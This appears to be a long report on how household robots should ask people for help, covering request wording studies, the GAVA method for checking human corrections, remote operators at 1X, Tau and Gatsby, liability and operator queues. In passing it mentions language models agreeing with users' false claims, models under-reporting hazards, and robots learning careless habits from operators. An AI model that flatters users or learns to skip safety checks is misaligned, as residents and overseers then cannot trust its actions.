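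Informed listeners succeeded in 76.2% of their trials and uninformed listeners in 47.9%, but the two groups received different mixes of requests. On the 321 requests that went to both, informed listeners succeeded 76.9% of the time and uninformed listeners 60.1%, so the fairer estimate of the gap is 17 percentage points rather than 28. The gap remained when Ekpo and colleagues allowed for several requests by the same writer or several trials by the same listener, but it was not statistically significant in a comparison of each listener's overall success rate (p = 0.076).

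The problem is clearest in the repair task, where the robot's parts had invented names, such as "Vornak" and "Torvin", that only the writers and informed listeners could see.

| What the request contained | Informed listeners | Uninformed listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible descriptions | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible descriptions only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The writers knew that a listener might not have the labels, yet 19 of these 105 requests gave only names. A household robot makes the same mistake if it asks a visitor about "the descaler" instead of "the purple bottle next to the sink".

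When listeners had to fetch an object, the gap was small and not statistically significant. In that task, the name of each room appeared when the listener entered it, so uninformed listeners could learn some of the missing information as they went. Ekpo and colleagues conclude that a request should focus on what the helper can't easily discover while helping. The robot would therefore need to describe the bucket to an adult at the office, but not to one in the kitchen who can look into it.

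Ekpo and colleagues also had three AI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) write 24 requests, without telling the models which kind of listener would read them. They then tested the requests on 70 people. Informed listeners succeeded 73.9% of the time and uninformed listeners 57.5%. The rate for uninformed listeners is higher than the 47.9% for all human-written requests but lower than the 60.1% for the matched ones. The two studies also ran separately, so the results don't show that models write better requests than people.

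The gap could be smaller in a real home, because residents can ask the robot what it means. It could also be larger, because 65% of the participants who named a field worked in or studied computing, engineering or robotics, and most families know less about machines than those participants did.

### Choosing words by what people will do

A robot that follows instructions has to work out which action a sentence calls for. Inverse semantics, a method from earlier work by the roboticist Stefanie Tellex and others, reverses this. The robot knows which action it needs, and looks for the words most likely to make a person carry it out. If a* is the needed action, the robot picks the request r with the highest value of

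p(a* | r, scene, listener)

The simplest version always says "Help me". A better one picks words that fit the scene, such as "Hand me the bottle", but it would say this even if there were three bottles. The full version predicts how a listener will interpret each sentence, so it would choose "Hand me the purple bottle next to the sink".

Based on the repair task results, if the robot estimates a 50% chance that its helper knows the part names, names alone should succeed in about 48% of cases, names with descriptions in 76%, and descriptions alone in 77%. If the chance is 80%, the figures become 73%, 86% and 82%, so the robot should use both names and descriptions. This calculation assumes that the wording caused the differences in the table, which the experiment does not prove because the writers chose their own words.

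Ekpo and colleagues tested two versions of the method, each of which chose one human-written request for each of eight game scenes. When the method considered only the scene, informed listeners succeeded with its chosen requests 87.5% of the time and uninformed listeners 25%. When it also predicted an average listener's success, both groups succeeded 62.5% of the time. Eight scenes provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that a household robot should word its requests for the particular person it is asking, rather than for an average member of the household.

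For the bucket, a message to an adult at work might read:

> What is in the mop bucket, and how do you know? It holds about three litres of clear liquid that I didn't put there, and there is an empty purple bottle beside it (photo, 14:02). I was going to add bleach, which would release a poisonous gas if the liquid contains vinegar, descaler or ammonia. I have capped the bleach. If I hear nothing by 14:04, I will put it away and leave the floor unmopped.

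The question comes first because a locked phone may show only the opening line. The message describes the bottle by its colour because the reader may not know the product's name. Like a message to a child, it gives the evidence but leaves out the robot's guess. It also explains what could go wrong, so an adult who has never heard the rule about vinegar can see why the question matters.

The warning may make some people answer "better not" when the bucket holds only plain water, but the only harm then is that the floor stays dirty. Ekpo and colleagues did not test warnings of this kind, so the size of the effect is unknown. The message is too long for someone standing in the kitchen, and "I was about to add bleach. What's in this bucket?" would be enough.

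### Treating an answer as a claim

Even a well-worded question can get a wrong answer. If the adult wrongly replies "It's only water", the robot could drop its concern and pour. Language models sometimes agree with a user's false statements, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A robot can also make the opposite mistake and reject a valid correction.

*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAVA, a method for deciding what to do when a person corrects a robot. GAVA treats the correction as a claim to check against the robot's observations. It accepts the claim if the observations support it and rejects the claim if they contradict it. If they do neither, GAVA estimates the loss from each of four responses.

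- Accept: (1 − π)L₁
- Reject: πL₂
- Clarify, by asking the person again: k + (1 − γ)m + γ(1 − η)[πL₂ + (1 − π)L₁]
- Inspect: i + (1 − ρ)r

Here π is the probability that the claim is true, L₁ is the loss from accepting a false claim, and L₂ is the loss from rejecting a true one. Asking again adds k to the loss and gets a clear reply with probability γ, and a clear reply is correct with probability η. If no clear reply comes, the robot accepts or rejects the claim, whichever has the lower loss, m. Inspecting adds i to the loss and shows whether the claim is true with probability ρ. If it doesn't, the robot uses the best of the other three responses, whose loss is r. GAVA inspects if the expected loss from inspecting is lower than r.

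Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to put a saltshaker in a drawer. A simulated person says that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no evidence either way, so π is 0.5, and with both losses set to 1, accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking again carries a penalty of 0.25 and inspecting a penalty of 0.10, so the robot inspects the cabinet. The cabinet is closed, so the robot opens it, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

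The robot has learned only that the saltshaker is not in cabinet 2. GAVA infers nothing about the other cabinets, and it treats an object's absence from a place as evidence only after the robot has seen everything there.

The same equations can handle "It's only water". In this invented example, the robot considers the claim 90% likely to be true, and the losses are 100 for gas and 5 for a dirty floor, as before. Accepting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and rejecting has one of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Asking again costs 1, settles the matter 70% of the time and brings a correct reply in 90% of those cases. Its expected loss is

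1 + 0.3 × 4.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) = 3.4

The robot could also read the label on the purple bottle. If reading it adds a loss of 1 and answers the question 60% of the time, the expected loss is 1 + 0.4 × 3.4, or about 2.4. The robot should read the label first, even though by its estimate the adult is probably right.

This calculation often overstates the benefit of asking again. A second question helps if the adult misunderstood the first, but an adult who misremembers filling the bucket will probably repeat the mistake, so the second reply is less reliable than the first. If the second reply's accuracy fell to 0.5, the expected loss from asking again would be 7.4, which is higher than the loss from leaving the bleach alone. GAVA's formula also assumes that the robot follows any clear reply instead of weighing it against what the robot already believed.

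### What GAVA achieved in simulation

Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that a program carries out by reading and writing text. They created 972 corrections, half true and half false, from 162 starting situations. A robot that always accepted corrections was right half the time, and so was one that accepted any correction it could carry out. GAVA and a robot that always inspected were both right every time. Their perfect scores depend on the simulation, in which opening a cabinet always reveals exactly what it contains.

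When Cheng and colleagues stopped GAVA from treating an absence as evidence, it could confirm true claims but never rejected a false one. A robot with this fault would appear to make no mistakes if someone counted only the claims it had settled.

GAVA may take less effort than constant inspection. In a further test, the simulated people sometimes gave wrong or unclear replies when the robot asked again. A version of GAVA that treated every reply as perfect made wrong decisions in 7.6% of cases. A version given the reliability of the replies made no wrong decisions, but its advantage in total cost was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

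Another version used counts of where objects were in the training tasks. The counts gave the correct location in 84% of situations in one group and 90% in another, so the robot could skip many inspections. It made four wrong decisions in 340 cases in the first group and four in 308 in the second, where a robot that relied on the counts without checking made 32. However, GAVA was not clearly better than a robot that used the same counts and could ask the person again but could not inspect.

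Four errors matter little when the robot is looking for a saltshaker, but the same reliance on what is usual is more dangerous with hazards. Most buckets hold water, and the more confidently a robot relies on that, the more readily it will accept someone's word that an unusual bucket is harmless. It will check anyway only if its calculation assigns a large enough loss to a wrong pour.

The evidence for GAVA comes entirely from text. Cheng and colleagues used no camera images, physical robots or human participants, and they created the false claims by naming another location the robot could reach. Every simulated robot completed every task, so wrong decisions only caused delays. In the kitchen, a camera may never show the difference between water and clear descaler, and the robot can't undo a pour.

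### When a second opinion helps

If neither the adult nor an inspection settles the matter, the robot can ask someone else. When two adults are each right 80% of the time, one adult's word is not enough to justify pouring. A single "safe" lowers the probability of danger from the original 20% to 5.9%, but the robot should pour only below about 4.8%, so it stops.

If both adults say "safe" and their errors are independent, the probability of danger is

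0.2 × 0.2² / (0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.8²) = 1.5%

and the robot can pour. But if the second adult merely repeats what the first one said, the probability stays at 5.9%. Between these extremes, suppose the second adult copies the first in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest. Two "safe" answers then justify pouring only if the share of copying is below about 69%.

Members of a household may make the same mistake because they learned about cleaning from each other or because they both remember the bucket as it was that morning. If 48% of adults don't know the rule about vinegar, there is a 23% chance that neither of two unrelated adults knows it, and the chance is probably higher for a couple. The robot should therefore ask the second adult before revealing the first one's answer. It should also ask each of them how they know, because two people who heard it from the same person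 count as one source.

A larger AI model on a company's servers can supply knowledge of chemistry that the robot's own model lacks. But it can't smell the bucket, and if it receives the same photograph, the clear liquid may mislead it too. A remote operator who sees only the camera picture has the same problem. Yao and colleagues found that the models they tested shared a tendency to under-report hazards, so two models agreeing that nothing is wrong is weaker evidence than it looks. If only one of them reports a hazard, the robot has good reason to stop. Here too, the robot should withhold its own guess and send only the photograph and the history of the bucket.

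A different kind of evidence is often more useful than another opinion on the same photograph. A strip of pH paper turns one colour in an acid descaler and another in ammonia, and its errors don't depend on anyone's memory. It would miss some hazards, such as alcohol, which is neutral and also reacts with bleach, but it would catch the two dangers in this example.

### Whose decision it is

A robot that questions what residents tell it may seem insulting, and one that refuses to act on their word takes away some of their authority in their own home. The robot may also be wrong. Setting the values at 100 for gas and 5 for a dirty floor also means deciding how much risk a family may take. If the manufacturer sets them, it makes that decision for every household that buys the robot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't show whether people would understand, prefer or trust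 a robot that behaves like GAVA.

This objection is convincing for preferences. A robot can't disprove "Fold the towels in thirds", and the resident doesn't owe the robot a reason. Facts are different, because a resident's authority over the kitchen doesn't change what is in the bucket. Many instructions contain both a preference and a factual claim. If a resident says "Use the blue bowl, it's fine in the microwave", the robot should accept the choice of bowl but check its underside for the microwave symbol.

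| What the resident says | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| "Leave the towels on the chair" | Leave them there |
| "Wash my wool jumper hot" | Warn once that it may shrink, then do it |
| "The smoke alarm works" | Offer to press the test button |
| "It's only water, pour the bleach" | Check, and decline if the danger remains too high |
| "Stop" | Stop without asking why |

The jumper belongs to the person who gives the instruction, so the robot should let them ruin it. Gas would also reach the child in the next room, who hasn't agreed to the risk. The danger to the child is a better reason to refuse than the robot's confidence in its own judgment.

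If the robot refuses to pour the bleach, an adult can still pour it. The robot should say where it has put the bleach and let them decide whether to use it. But for a resident who has a robot because they can't lift a bucket, a refusal comes close to a ban. The robot should also offer another way to clean the floor that doesn't require anyone to prove what was in the bucket, such as emptying it, rinsing it and starting again with fresh water.

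A needless stop usually does little harm, but it is dangerous if the robot is closing a leaking gas valve. The robot should still stop moving at once, because the person may have a hand in the way, and it should immediately say that the gas is still on.

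## Remote operators and what they can do

When neither the robot nor anyone at home can settle a question, a remote operator may be able to help. Unlike a resident, the operator works for a company, which can choose, train and replace them. Companies use operators because robots can't yet do most chores reliably on their own. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in 2026 that companies had commercially deployed robots that navigate autonomously, but not robots that do most household tasks autonomously.

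A company can provide an operator by appointment, throughout each visit, or only when the robot gets stuck. This choice largely determines whether anyone is watching when the robot finds an unknown liquid in the bucket.

### 1X's experts by appointment

1X, a Norwegian-American company, sells a humanoid home robot called NEO. The company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), lists tasks NEO can do from the first day, such as opening the door to guests, fetching items and turning off the lights. For a chore NEO doesn't know, the owner schedules a "1X Expert" to guide it. 1X's order page, *NEO*, calls this Scheduled Expert Mode and gives laundry as the example. The expert supervises the robot remotely to finish the chore and help the robot learn it.

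This service differs from answering a request for help because the owner books the expert in advance, for a chore they already know is too hard for the robot. Requests for help come from the robot without warning, often during a chore it can normally do. Suppose NEO works ten hours a week, one of them with an expert. If unexpected hazards are equally likely at any working hour, nine out of ten will occur when no expert is connected.

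A booked session can still help with a hazard that the owner foresees. For example, an owner who wants the shower descaled can book an expert for that hour and mention the bleach in the same cupboard. But an owner wouldn't book a session because of the descaler left in the mop bucket, since an owner who remembered it would empty the bucket.

As of February 2026, the order page listed no expert whom the robot or its owner could call without a booking. According to the page, owners can monitor and communicate with NEO remotely through a phone app, and those with a virtual-reality (VR) headset can control the robot themselves from anywhere.

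An owner who does this becomes a remote operator who knows the home. An adult at the office could steer NEO to the cupboard under the sink, see that the descaler is missing and work out where it went. A stranger wouldn't know it was missing. Few people keep a VR headset at work, though, so most will have to rely on the app.

### Whether NEO has reached customers

Reports conflict on whether any customer has a NEO yet. At the launch in October 2025, 1X promised to start delivering in the US in 2026 and in other countries in 2027. Mielnik expected the robot to reach American homes at the end of 2026 (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, a Polish article from July 2026).

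In October 2026, Hale wrote in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* that NEO "ships to US homes". The same month, Mchunu described it in *1X NEO Review (2026)* as available for pre-order. The Russian outlet Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that NEO was already on sale for $20,000 and worked under an operator in a VR headset.

Some of the disagreement may come from how 1X sells the robot. A buyer pays a $200 deposit, joins a waiting list and can complete the purchase only after 1X invites them to. A journalist could call that "on sale" long before any customer receives a robot. As of early December 2026, the first delivery to a customer remains unconfirmed, so there is no record yet of how Expert Mode works for ordinary households.

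### Tau's operator for every robot

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells cleaning visits instead of robots. Its staff bring a humanoid robot to the home, and an operator controls it for the whole visit. The service began in late July 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that it had cleaned more than 50 homes after about a month.

According to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026), one trained operator controls the robot throughout the visit and watches live pictures from cameras on its head and both wrists. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* adds that the operators are background-checked employees who work at Tau's facility in the city. AI helps with the robot's balance and motor control while the operator drives it.

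The AI's share of the work is growing. In August, Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told CBS News that the robot didn't know where to vacuum and that people mostly directed it. In November, cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help. For chores such as making a bed or folding laundry, the operator performs the movements, and sensors transmit them for the robot to copy. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that a person still operated each robot in early December and that Tau usually sent two robots to each visit.

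An operator who steers every movement has to look at the bucket before pouring anything into it, but one who only supervises while the robot mops by itself may be looking elsewhere. As the robot improves at mopping, Tau can't assume that its operators will notice hazards as reliably as they did when they steered it.

Tau also requires an adult to stay home for the full visit. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants the cleaning done while they are out, but it means the operator is never the only person available to help.

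Providing one operator for each robot takes a lot of staff. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Koch set a target of 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each visit takes two robots an hour, that would require 2,000 operator-hours a week, or 50 people each driving robots for 40 hours. Koch expects to phase the operators out around 2028 or 2029. Before then, Tau could save money by having each operator watch several robots, but when a robot asks for help, its operator might be busy with a robot in another home.

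### Operators who step in when needed

Gatsby, another San Francisco start-up, offers robot cleanings for a flat $150. PYMNTS reports that the robot works with no live operator, but according to KG95's *Who's Ready for a Robot Housekeeper?* (2026), it does only routine work alone, and human operators can log in remotely to help. Both accounts can be true if no operator watches the whole visit but one connects when the robot has trouble.

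| Company | When an operator is connected | If the robot finds an unknown liquid |
|---|---|---|
| 1X | At times the owner booked | Outside those times, the robot has to ask the household |
| Tau | Throughout the visit | The operator may see it too, and an adult is at home |
| Gatsby | When an operator logs in to help | Somebody, or the robot itself, must first notice the problem |

Gatsby's arrangement is the closest to help on call. But an operator who isn't watching depends on the robot to ask for help. In the simulated home inspections described earlier, the best AI model found fewer than 35% of the hazards. If a robot noticed 35% of hazards, even a perfect operator who answered at once could help with only those.

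An operator who watches throughout can also catch hazards that the robot misses. If the operator notices 60% of all hazards (an invented figure), independently of the robot, the two together notice 1 − 0.65 × 0.4, or 74%, where 0.65 is the share the robot misses. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a bottle hidden from the robot's cameras is also hidden from the operator.

A company can also put a human helper in the room with the robot. The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) mentions reports that the Chinese company X Square Robot runs robots in homes alongside human cleaners, for roughly $7. A cleaner in the room can smell what is in a bucket, and probably knows more about descaler than someone hired to steer a robot.

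### The Wall Street Journal's NEO test

The technology journalist Joanna Stern tried NEO for the Wall Street Journal in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the robot did none of its tasks in the test autonomously. Fortune also reported that it sometimes fell over and needed a 1X employee in a VR headset for complicated chores such as vacuuming. The Jerusalem Post describes a demonstration by Stern in which an operator handled most of the tasks, including cleaning out a dishwasher and folding clothes.

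The test took place before NEO had any customers, so it doesn't show what the robot can do at the end of 2026. In *Home robots can already walk* (July 2026), Vargas still considered reliable autonomy the missing part, even though NEO's hands had gained tactile sensing and finer force control.

In a fully teleoperated demonstration, the robot does not need to ask for help because a person is already making the decisions. Such a video shows a family how well an operator can load a dishwasher using NEO, but not whether NEO alone would recognise an unsafe bucket and stop.

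*MIT Investigation*, a summary of a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article, reports that companies often obscure how much human work lies behind robots they market as autonomous. The article used 1X's Expert Mode as an example. Residents need to know when a person is in control, since they may explain less if they think they are dealing with a machine, or assume it knows things that its operator doesn't. Tau tells customers in its terms that "a person is controlling it."

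### MIT Technology Review's Tau test

In 2026 a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a Tau cleaning without at first saying they were a journalist, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. Tau didn't charge for the visit and offered another. The second visit went more smoothly, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

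Weinzierl blamed the stalls on heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The operator was on duty but couldn't help. Remote help therefore depends on working equipment as well as on an available operator.

A robot that relies on an operator needs a fallback action that works without one. If the operator's equipment fails while the robot is holding an open bottle of bleach, the robot has to set the bottle down by itself. Koch described a safety mode in which the robot lies down on the floor, but the operator switches that mode on. Lying down is also the wrong response when the robot is on the stairs or holding an open bottle.

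*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a separate monitor that watches the robot, the people and the room, and can slow or stop the robot under fixed safety rules without waiting for the AI model's decision. Such a monitor could also watch the connection to the operator. If the connection failed, the monitor would make the robot carry out a short sequence prepared in advance, such as setting the bottle upright, moving its hand away and standing still.

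The operator may not have noticed that the taps were dripping. A slow drip is easier to hear than to see, but Tau keeps its robots' microphones switched off, and an operator may not be able to feel through a claw whether a tap is fully closed. This is a guess, and two visits are too few to show how often such mistakes happen. But a tap left running over a blocked sink could flood a kitchen, so an operator should look at each tap again before leaving the room.

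### Skill with a robot and knowledge of hazards

Operators learn to move a robot through a crowded room and grasp things with its hands. These skills help when the robot is stuck behind a chair, but an operator can have them without knowing what happens when bleach and descaler mix. Tau and 1X use the words "trained" and "Expert", but neither word means that the operator has learned about chemicals, wiring or medicines.

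Tau's operators would benefit from knowing some chemistry. The company advertises deep cleaning that includes scrubbing grout and removing stubborn build-up, and people often use bleach or acidic products for these jobs. If the operators know no more than the public, about half of them would not know the rule against mixing bleach and vinegar, even on the generous estimate used earlier.

Cameras limit what even a well-informed operator can learn. NEO's hardware list includes two high-resolution cameras and four microphones, but no sensor for smell or gas. Tau's cameras show the room from its head and each wrist.

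| Question | What an operator can do | What the operator lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I get round this chair?" | Steer the robot past it | Nothing important |
| "Which product is this?" | Hold the label up to a camera | Certainty that the bottle still holds its original contents |
| "What is this clear liquid?" | Look for empty containers nearby | Its smell, and any memory of who filled the bucket |
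| "Is this hob still hot?" | Look for a warning light | The feeling of heat |
| "Is this socket safe?" | Look for scorch marks | A burning smell, and an electrician's training |
| "Whose pill is this on the floor?" | Read the marks on it | Knowledge of who takes what |

A remote operator who receives no sound from the robot can't hear a smoke alarm, a hissing gas pipe or a crying child. NEO's microphones could pick these up, but the operator hears them only if 1X transmits the sound. Similarly, NEO may register pressure on a fingertip that the operator doesn't feel.

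Tau avoids some of these problems by limiting the work its robots do. They don't climb ladders, move heavy furniture, clean up biohazards or do anything involving medication or cash. In a 2025 video, the reviewer Marques Brownlee also gave medicines as an example of something dangerous for a robot to get wrong. But a robot that is only vacuuming may still find a pill on the carpet, and the operator then has to know to leave it alone and show it to an adult.

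Operators also know little about the particular home. Tau gives them the customer's instructions before each visit, including which rooms to avoid. The company could add questions to the booking form about which cleaning products are in use and whether any containers hold something other than what their labels describe. The answers would go out of date, but the operator would know about the descaler.

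An operator who is a stranger also has no authority of their own in the house. A customer who books a kitchen cleaning has agreed to have the counters wiped, but not necessarily to have bleach used on a wooden floor. The operator is therefore most useful for physical help and less useful for facts about the home, and should get a resident's permission for anything unusual.

### Moving the camera to find better evidence

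A remote operator can drive the robot around to look for a better view, whereas an adult who gets a photograph on a phone has to judge from whatever it shows.

An operator who sees only a bucket of clear liquid and answers "that's water" tells the robot nothing new. But if the operator first finds the purple bottle behind the bin and turns its label to the wrist camera, the answer is based on evidence the robot didn't have.

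A company can make it a rule that operators never identify a liquid by its appearance. The operator must find its container, get an answer from someone who saw it being poured, or treat the liquid as dangerous. Anyone who can steer the robot could follow this rule without knowing chemistry, as long as the robot then checks the product's name against its list of dangerous mixtures.

Tau's arrangement also affects whom the robot should ask. In the earlier example, asking a remote operator wasn't worthwhile because the burden of the request outweighed the benefit of the answer. A Tau operator is already connected and looking at the kitchen, so another question adds almost no burden and becomes worth asking.

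The adult who has to stay home is still a better source, with an expected loss of 2.2 instead of 3.6, so the operator should ask that adult about the liquid before deciding alone.

### Asking a question without hearing the answer

A Tau operator can speak to residents through the robot but can't hear their replies. KTVU quotes the company's website: "your operator can talk, and cannot hear you." For example, an operator who asks what is in a bucket won't hear an adult call out "descaler!"

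An operator who can speak to people in the home but can't hear them may be tempted to ask yes-or-no questions that they can answer by nodding, such as "Is it safe to pour the bleach?" A nod is easy to misread, because the adult may only mean that they heard the question, or may be nodding at someone on the phone.

The operator can ask to see something instead: "Please hold up the bottle that you emptied into this bucket." An adult who filled the bucket from the tap can point to the tap, and one who doesn't know what is in it can shrug. The adult could type a more complicated answer into an app, or write it on paper and show it to the camera.

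One-way sound is more dangerous when someone wants the robot to stop. The Gadgeteer reports that Tau's terms let anyone present stop the visit at any time. But the operator can't hear someone shout, and the cameras may not show a person behind the robot. The robot should have a large button on its body that stops it without the operator's help, and Tau's staff should show everyone in the home where the button is when they arrive. A small device that recognises only the word "stop" could also stop the robot without sending any sound to the company.

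Koch told CBS News that Tau's operators also monitor the robots to keep them and people from getting too close to each other. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that a humanoid can fall over and hit someone while thrashing to get up. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he said. An operator absorbed in reading a label through the wrist camera may not see a toddler walk up behind the robot.

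### Why operators can still be good helpers

Despite these gaps, an operator is an adult who is awake and at work, which no household can guarantee. The robot doesn't have to judge from a voice whether it is talking to a child, or interrupt someone's meeting or shower to get help. This is very useful at two in the afternoon, when the whole family may be at school or work.

A company can also measure how accurate its operators are, which a family can hardly do. The test described earlier shows which operators can find the label and which guess from the colour, but it requires 59 dangerous buckets, and a household would take more than eleven years to encounter that many. A company can prepare them in a training kitchen, along with about as many harmless ones, because otherwise an operator who called everything dangerous would pass. At five minutes per bucket, the test takes about ten hours.

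Operators can also share what they learn in different homes. If one finds descaler in an unmarked spray bottle, the company can warn the others that evening. Suppose Tau reaches 1,000 visits a week, one visit in a hundred involves an unidentified liquid, and a fifth of those liquids are dangerous. Its operators would then encounter two dangerous liquids a week, or 59 in about seven months. These rates are invented, but at those rates the couple of hundred cleanings Tau had completed by November would have involved fewer than one dangerous liquid, so Tau's experience so far is almost no evidence of how its operators deal with rare hazards.

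An operator is also less likely to make the same mistake as the family, because a stranger has no memory of the bucket that could be wrong. When an adult with an accuracy of 0.8 says "safe", the probability of danger is still 5.9%, which is too high for the robot to pour. If an operator with an accuracy of 0.85 also says "safe" without having heard the adult's answer, the probability falls to 1.1%.

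A remote operator sees through the same cameras as the robot, so the two may make the same mistakes. The operator's agreement therefore adds little to the robot's guess unless the operator has found new evidence.

### When the robot learns from the operator

The operator's decision can also affect other homes, because Tau trains its AI on what the robots record during visits, including every movement the operators command. Koch says the robots will first learn to imitate human performance and then to exceed it.

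A robot that learns by imitation can copy bad habits along with good ones. If an operator pours bleach into a bucket without checking what's in it, and the bucket happens to hold water, the recording shows a floor cleaned quickly. Most buckets hold nothing dangerous to mix with bleach, so most careless pours would look like successes. An operator who stops to find the label takes longer, so if the company selects training examples by speed and a clean floor, it will teach the robot to skip the check.

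To prevent this, the company has to record why the operator stopped as well as how the robot moved. A note such as "unknown liquid, found descaler bottle, did not pour" would give the robot information that the video might not. Reviewers should also look for unsafe pours that caused no harm and keep them out of the training examples. Otherwise the robot may ask for help less often because it has learned to be as careless as its operators.

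### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

If an operator tells the robot to pour and the kitchen fills with gas, the household will want to know who pays. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) don't settle this. The company limits its total liability, even for negligence, to the $200 deposit, which wouldn't pay for much medical care. It also notes that some states don't allow such limits.

Those terms cover the pre-order, but a customer who buys the robot must accept separate Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at purchase. Before booking an expert, an owner should check whether 1X accepts responsibility in the Terms of Sale for what its experts do, and whether that changes if the owner approved the action.

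Tau employs its operators, which should make it clearer who is responsible. An employer is usually liable when an employee's carelessness at work causes harm, although a contract may limit what a customer can claim. The mistake is the company's if the operator never asked about the bucket, and shared if the adult held up an empty water jug and forgot about the descaler. KTVU notes that the operator and the AI control the robot jointly, so the company would also have to establish whether the operator or the AI moved the arm.

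Tau's records would help with that, because they include the operator's commands. But the company holds those records, and they contain no sound. A resident who shouted "don't pour that!" would have no recording to prove it. A written message in an app would protect both sides better, and it could reach the operator in time.

A customer who ends a Tau visit early loses the $30 fee unless the company decides to refund it, according to The Gadgeteer's July report. The fee is small, but the risk of losing it discourages people from stopping the robot when they are unsure. Tau should refund anyone who stops a visit because of a safety concern.

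Gatsby has made a simpler promise to replace any items that its robot damages during a cleaning, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. That would cover a broken vase but not an injury.

Households may not be able to rely on insurance either. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) describes the year the historian Emily Kate Genatowski spent living with a humanoid. The robot broke dishes, and no company would insure it. Her experience doesn't show what every insurer would do, but it gives owners a reason to ask their own before the robot arrives.

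KQED reports that a proposed county resolution in California would set up a permitting process to track where companies deploy humanoids. Its sponsor, Mueller, said the data could help the county assess risks such as fires, other safety issues and job losses. If permits also required companies to report harm that followed an operator's decision, the county could compare services that keep an operator connected throughout with those that connect one only when the robot requests help.

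## How long a remote answer takes

A remote operator may answer a robot's request within seconds, or so late that the answer is useless. The time divides into five stages.

1. Owner approval. A resident agrees to let an operator connect.
2. Waiting for a free operator. The request sits in a queue while every operator is busy with another robot.
3. Connecting. The robot's pictures and controls open on the operator's screen.
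4. Understanding the scene. The operator works out what the robot was doing and what looks wrong.
5. Controlling the robot. The operator steers it through the job, or sends an answer and lets the robot do the rest.

A Tau operator stays connected for the whole visit, so only the last two stages apply. An owner who books a 1X expert settles the first three stages in advance. A robot that calls for help unexpectedly may go through all five.

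### What companies have measured

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published times for any of these stages in homes. The nearest comparison is driverless vehicles, which also ask remote staff for help when they are unsure. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers how long this takes. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave no figure for Aurora's trucks but wrote that a truck must stay safe even if nobody responds. Waymo told Markey that the average time from a car's request to the operator's advice was "a matter of seconds". That average combines transmission time with the operator's time to review the question and respond, so it doesn't show which takes longer. Waymo's cars also settle most of their questions themselves before an operator answers.

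*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on replies from seven self-driving vehicle companies, lists average one-way transmission times of 100 to 300 milliseconds (ms), with worst cases of 333 ms at Zoox and 500 ms at May Mobility. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median of about 150 ms for the company's American centres and 250 ms for those abroad. These figures are for one message on a connection that is already open. None of the companies told the senator how often its vehicles need help.

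| Stage | Public measurements |
|---|---|
| Owner approval | None |
| Waiting for a free operator | None for homes; part of Waymo's "matter of seconds" |
| Connecting | None for opening a connection; 100 to 300 ms per message on an open one |
| Understanding the scene | None for homes; part of Waymo's "matter of seconds" |
| Controlling the robot | Laboratory tests only |

Some of these stages can overlap. Suppose a resident takes two minutes to approve and the queue takes one minute. The robot waits three minutes if it joins the queue after the resident approves, but two if it joins when it asks the resident.

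The time an operator takes to understand the scene is harder to shorten safely. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The office asks whether the operator saw an outdated picture, which is still not known. An operator who has just connected to a robot in a kitchen also has more to work out than one who only has to confirm that a traffic light is dark, and may not see everything relevant, such as an empty bottle behind the robot that explains the bucket.

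### A queue with 30 operators

In a made-up example, a company has 30 operators on duty, and each request takes one of them 3 minutes. One operator can handle 20 requests an hour, so all 30 can handle 600.

At 500 requests an hour, waits are short. If requests arrive at random and vary in length around the 3-minute average, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) shows that three-quarters go straight to an operator and the rest wait 36 seconds on average. At 580 an hour the company still has enough operators, but the average wait over all requests rises from 9 seconds to about 2.4 minutes, because operators have so little spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

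If a shared event, such as a faulty software update that makes robots uncertain about plain water, raises demand to 1,000 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 400 an hour. A request that arrives after 15 minutes has 100 others ahead of it and waits 10 minutes. One that arrives after an hour has 400 ahead of it and waits 40 minutes.

When demand falls back to 500 requests an hour after the event, the operators can clear only 100 old requests an hour, so the backlog takes four hours to disappear. To keep up with 1,000 requests an hour, they would have to finish each one in 1 minute 48 seconds, and they would probably do that by looking around less.

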